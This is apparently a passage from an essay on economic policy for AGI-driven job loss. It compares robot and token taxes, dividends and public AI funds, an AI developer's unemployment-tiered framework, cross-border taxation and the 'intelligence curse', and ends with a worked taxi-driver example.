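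| Cost of an hour of robot work | Wage without the tax | Best tax per robot hour | Wage with the tax | Revenue per hour of human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $30 | $10 | $40 | $0 |
| $20 | $20 | $10 | $30 | $14 |
| $10 | $10 | $5 | $15 | $90 |

While robots are expensive, the best tax keeps firms from using any and preserves the old wage. When robots cost $20, firms use some despite the tax, and workers receive $44 in total, more than before robots existed. At $10, workers get most of their income from the tax revenue rather than from wages. The revenue is so large because firms in the model can add robots at a constant price, which real shortages of chips and power would prevent. But the pattern matches the general result that redistribution eventually replaces steering.

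The tax also lowers total income, by about a fifth when robots cost $20. A government able to tax capital owners without discouraging investment could leave robots untaxed and make everyone richer.

Two other models imply that an automation tax should depend on whether workers can change jobs. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2020) finds that it is best to tax robots while today's routine workers, who can no longer move into other occupations, are still in the labour force, and that the best rate is zero once they retire. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that a tax on AI becomes worthwhile when people in cognitive jobs start to consider switching to manual ones. Neither result supports a permanent tax to preserve occupations for people who haven't entered them yet.

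### What the tax collector would count

An American employer pays 7.65% payroll tax on most wages, so replacing someone who earns $60,000 saves $4,590 in tax on top of the salary. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, consider closing this gap with a payroll tax on AI, but point out that nobody knows how to measure an AI worker's "pay". A tax on layoffs would be easier to measure, but it would miss a start-up that uses agents instead of ever hiring anyone. A tax on profits would also fall on companies that make their money without AI. South Korea's so-called robot tax avoided these problems by changing a tax credit for investment in automation.

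A newer idea is to tax tokens, the pieces of text that language models read and write. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a percentage charge at the point of sale. A percentage works better than a fixed fee because token prices change so fast. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites an estimate that the price per token has fallen about 200-fold a year. A $1 fee on tokens that cost $10 is a 10% tax, but a year later the same tokens would cost 5 cents, and the fee would be 20 times their price.

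An AI company could report fewer tokens than it sold or secretly substitute a cheaper model. Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud providers check the company's figures against their own records. If that failed, the authorities would charge a standard amount for each kind of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model itself. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't yet know how to do the first two reliably. A business could also avoid the tax by running a free model on its own computers.

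More importantly, their tax wouldn't discourage firms from replacing workers, though it may be a sensible way to raise money. They would tax only sales to final consumers, such as a person who chats with an AI about recipes, and exempt AI that businesses buy, to avoid distorting production. A company that replaced its accounts department with agents would therefore pay no tax on them.

In the United States, taxes have one practical advantage over a ban. Faivre and Cen note that Congress can pass tax bills with a simple majority, while opponents in the Senate can usually block other legislation unless 60 of the 100 senators support it.

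### Sharing the proceeds

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) points out that if AI raises total output, transfers could leave every group of workers better off. Suppose output doubles from 100 to 200 while labour's share falls from 60% to 20%. Workers' income falls from 60 to 40, and owners' income rises from 40 to 160. Taxing owners' income at 12.5% and giving the proceeds to workers would bring workers back to 60. Restoring their 60% share would take a 50% tax. Governments would also have to replace the revenue they now get from taxing wages.

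A universal basic income would pay everyone a regular sum whether or not they worked, so nobody would have to prove that AI had taken their job. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) reviews research suggesting that consumption taxes could raise much of the money during the transition, because they discourage investment less than taxes on capital do. But people would also pay the tax when they spent their basic income. If a 20% tax raised all prices by 20%, a payment of $12,000 would buy only what $10,000 bought before the tax.

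Another option is for the public to own part of the AI companies. Faivre and Cen describe a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would impose a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in shares, to start a public fund. Shares gain value even when a company reinvests its profits and pays little tax. Owning shares would also give the government a financial reason to regulate the companies leniently, and a stronger reason never to forbid AGI.

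Anthropic (2026) published a US policy framework in June that ties its proposals to the unemployment rate.

| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for all Americans, insurance against lower pay in a new job, training grants, tax credits for firms that redeploy staff |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, support for people who have used them up, rules that slow displacement |
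| Above past peaks | Long-term income support, and possibly a basic income, a public fund or taxes on AI use |

The most surprising item is the rules to slow displacement, which Anthropic says would have to apply to every firm. So a leading AI developer accepts that, at least in a severe downturn, governments might have to limit how fast companies replace people.

The framework is weakest where AGI would matter most. Anthropic isn't ready to recommend specific policies for the top tier and lists the basic income only as a candidate. Investment accounts grow slowly, so $1,000 set aside at birth and growing at 5% a year would be worth about $2,400 at 18. Unemployment could also stay low while AGI pushed down pay or graduates gave up looking for work, though Anthropic says governments should watch wages and participation too. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company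 is committing $350 million of its own money to research and fellowships, not to people who lose their jobs.

### Who could tax whom?

Most leading AI companies are American or Chinese. If the United States taxed its companies or took shares in them, it would probably spend the proceeds on Americans. Irwin and colleagues therefore want countries to tax AI where customers use it. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* likewise argues that Britain could tax the value AI creates there, wherever the servers are.

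The United States might retaliate. When European countries taxed the local revenue of large technology companies, Washington threatened them with tariffs. Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries act in groups, since the European Union is a much harder target than any of its members alone.

Taxing AI where customers use it still wouldn't help everyone who loses work. Suppose an American bank replaces a call centre in Manila with AI. The workers who lose their wages are in the Philippines, but the customers, the bank and the AI company are all in the United States, so the Philippine government has nothing to tax. Many poorer countries also lack a good way to pay people. Anthropic's framework cites an estimate that only 52% of the world's population has any form of social protection.

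An important argument for a global ban on AGI is that it would protect workers in Manila as well as in Ohio, even though workers in Manila have no vote in the country that would collect the tax.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that even citizens of the country where the AI companies are based shouldn't count on a share of the gains. Governments build schools and roads partly because productive citizens pay more tax, and companies treat skilled staff well because they need them. If AGI did the work, neither would get much in return for investing in people. Workers couldn't threaten to strike, and a government whose soldiers and officials were machines would have less to fear from a revolt.

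Drago and Laine compare this to the resource curse, in which many countries rich in oil or minerals have poor populations and bad governments. Rulers who live on oil money don't need to educate or consult the people who would otherwise pay taxes. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect, since oil runs out and still takes some workers to extract.

Outcomes also vary widely in Drago and Laine's own evidence. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each was ruled by a single autocrat from the 1970s until after 2010. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Neither government depended much on its people's taxes, so something else must explain the gap. Drago and Laine cite research that attributes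 generous welfare in Oman and other Gulf monarchies to rulers' fear of revolt, but they doubt that rulers would still have this fear once they had AI surveillance and cheap armed drones.

Norway is the best-known exception. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2011) describe it as the prime example of combining great natural wealth with high growth and low inequality. Its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine credit good government, since Norway was already a stable democracy with little corruption when it found oil. They think few countries could copy it. One reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objects that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for the comparison to show that institutions explain their different outcomes.

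Norway is only a partial test because its government gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and still needs Norwegians to work and pay taxes. Its example shows that a democracy can share a windfall, but not that it would keep sharing if its people had nothing else to bargain with. The fund is also too small to live on, since withdrawing 3% a year would give each Norwegian about $9,000. Paying every American as much would take a fund of about $100 trillion, more than three years of US output.

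Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016, after oil revenue collapsed, the governor cut it to about half the amount set by the usual formula. Alaskans still get a dividend, but its size is now part of the annual budget fight.

Pensioners are better evidence against the curse. Most do no paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them and politicians are afraid to cut their benefits. Votes can evidently protect people whose labour nobody needs. But unlike people who have never had a job, pensioners paid into the system for decades and have the support of workers who expect to retire themselves.

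In established democracies, sharing the gains would probably last for a long time. The danger is greater in autocracies, and nobody knows what would happen over several generations, because no democracy has ever had an economy that hardly needed its people's labor. If people's bargaining power is going to shrink, they should claim their share early, in a form that is hard to take back. Shares that each citizen owns are safer than a payment that legislators vote on every year.

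A ban also depends on politics, and the companies that would resist paying a dividend would lobby to repeal it. But unlike a dividend, a ban leaves people with jobs while it lasts, and therefore with some power to defend it. Even so, Drago and Laine don't propose one. In a later chapter of *The Intelligence Curse*, they call for technology that lets people create economic value "well after AGI".

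### The case for letting jobs go

The opposing view is that work is mostly a burden, which people accept because they need the money. Over the last 150 years, the full-time working week in rich countries has fallen from around 60 hours to 40 or fewer, and hardly anyone wants the old hours back. On this view, a law that preserves jobs by forbidding better machines is like a law against washing machines. If a firm has to pay someone $40,000 a year to do what AGI could do almost free, it would be kinder to give them the money and let them spend the day as they like. A ban would also slow medical research that AGI could help with.

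Korinek and Stiglitz's 2020 draft gives two reasons to prefer jobs to transfers. Large transfers may be hard to sustain politically, and jobs give people identity, pride and meaning as well as income. The second reason is less convincing as an argument for a ban. Many retired people are happy without a job, and many people with dull or dangerous jobs would quit at once if they kept the same income. People who value work could still do it for little or no pay, as volunteers do now. The political reason is harder to answer, because abundance is of little use to people who can't get a share of it. Drago and Laine accept that abundance could keep people comfortable, but wouldn't trust any arrangement that left people powerless.

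### One driver under each policy

Suppose a taxi driver earns $22 an hour, or $44,000 a year, and a driverless system can do the same work for $14 an hour. Suppose also that each policy works as intended. The figures are invented.

| Policy | What the driver does | Income per year |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid AGI | Loses the taxi job and becomes a care assistant at $18 an hour | $36,000 |
| Steer with a tax of $6 per driverless hour | Keeps driving, for $20 an hour | $40,000 |
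| Allow AGI and share the proceeds | Can earn at most $5 an hour in any job, and receives a dividend | $10,000 plus the dividend |

The tax looks best at first, though passengers pay for it in higher fares. If the driverless system's cost fell to $4, the tax would have to rise to $16 to keep the driver's pay at $20, and passengers might reasonably object. A few years of protection may be enough for a driver of 60, but help changing occupation would be better for a driver of 25. Steering could provide some of that help. For example, public health insurance might pay drivers to escort frail patients to hospital and stay with them, which a driverless car can't do.

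With AGI, the driver would need a $26,000 dividend to be as well off as under the ban. Paying that to about 260 million American adults would cost $6.8 trillion a year, which is about 23% of current American output but would be only 11% if AGI doubled output. A dividend twice as large would then cost about 23% of output and leave the driver much better off than either of the other policies.

So a permanent ban is necessary to protect this driver only if the dividend is unreliable. An American driver has some reason to trust it, while one in Manila has much less. A temporary ban is easier to defend in both countries, because it would give governments time to set up funds, accounts and agreements about cross-border taxes while workers could still strike to demand them.
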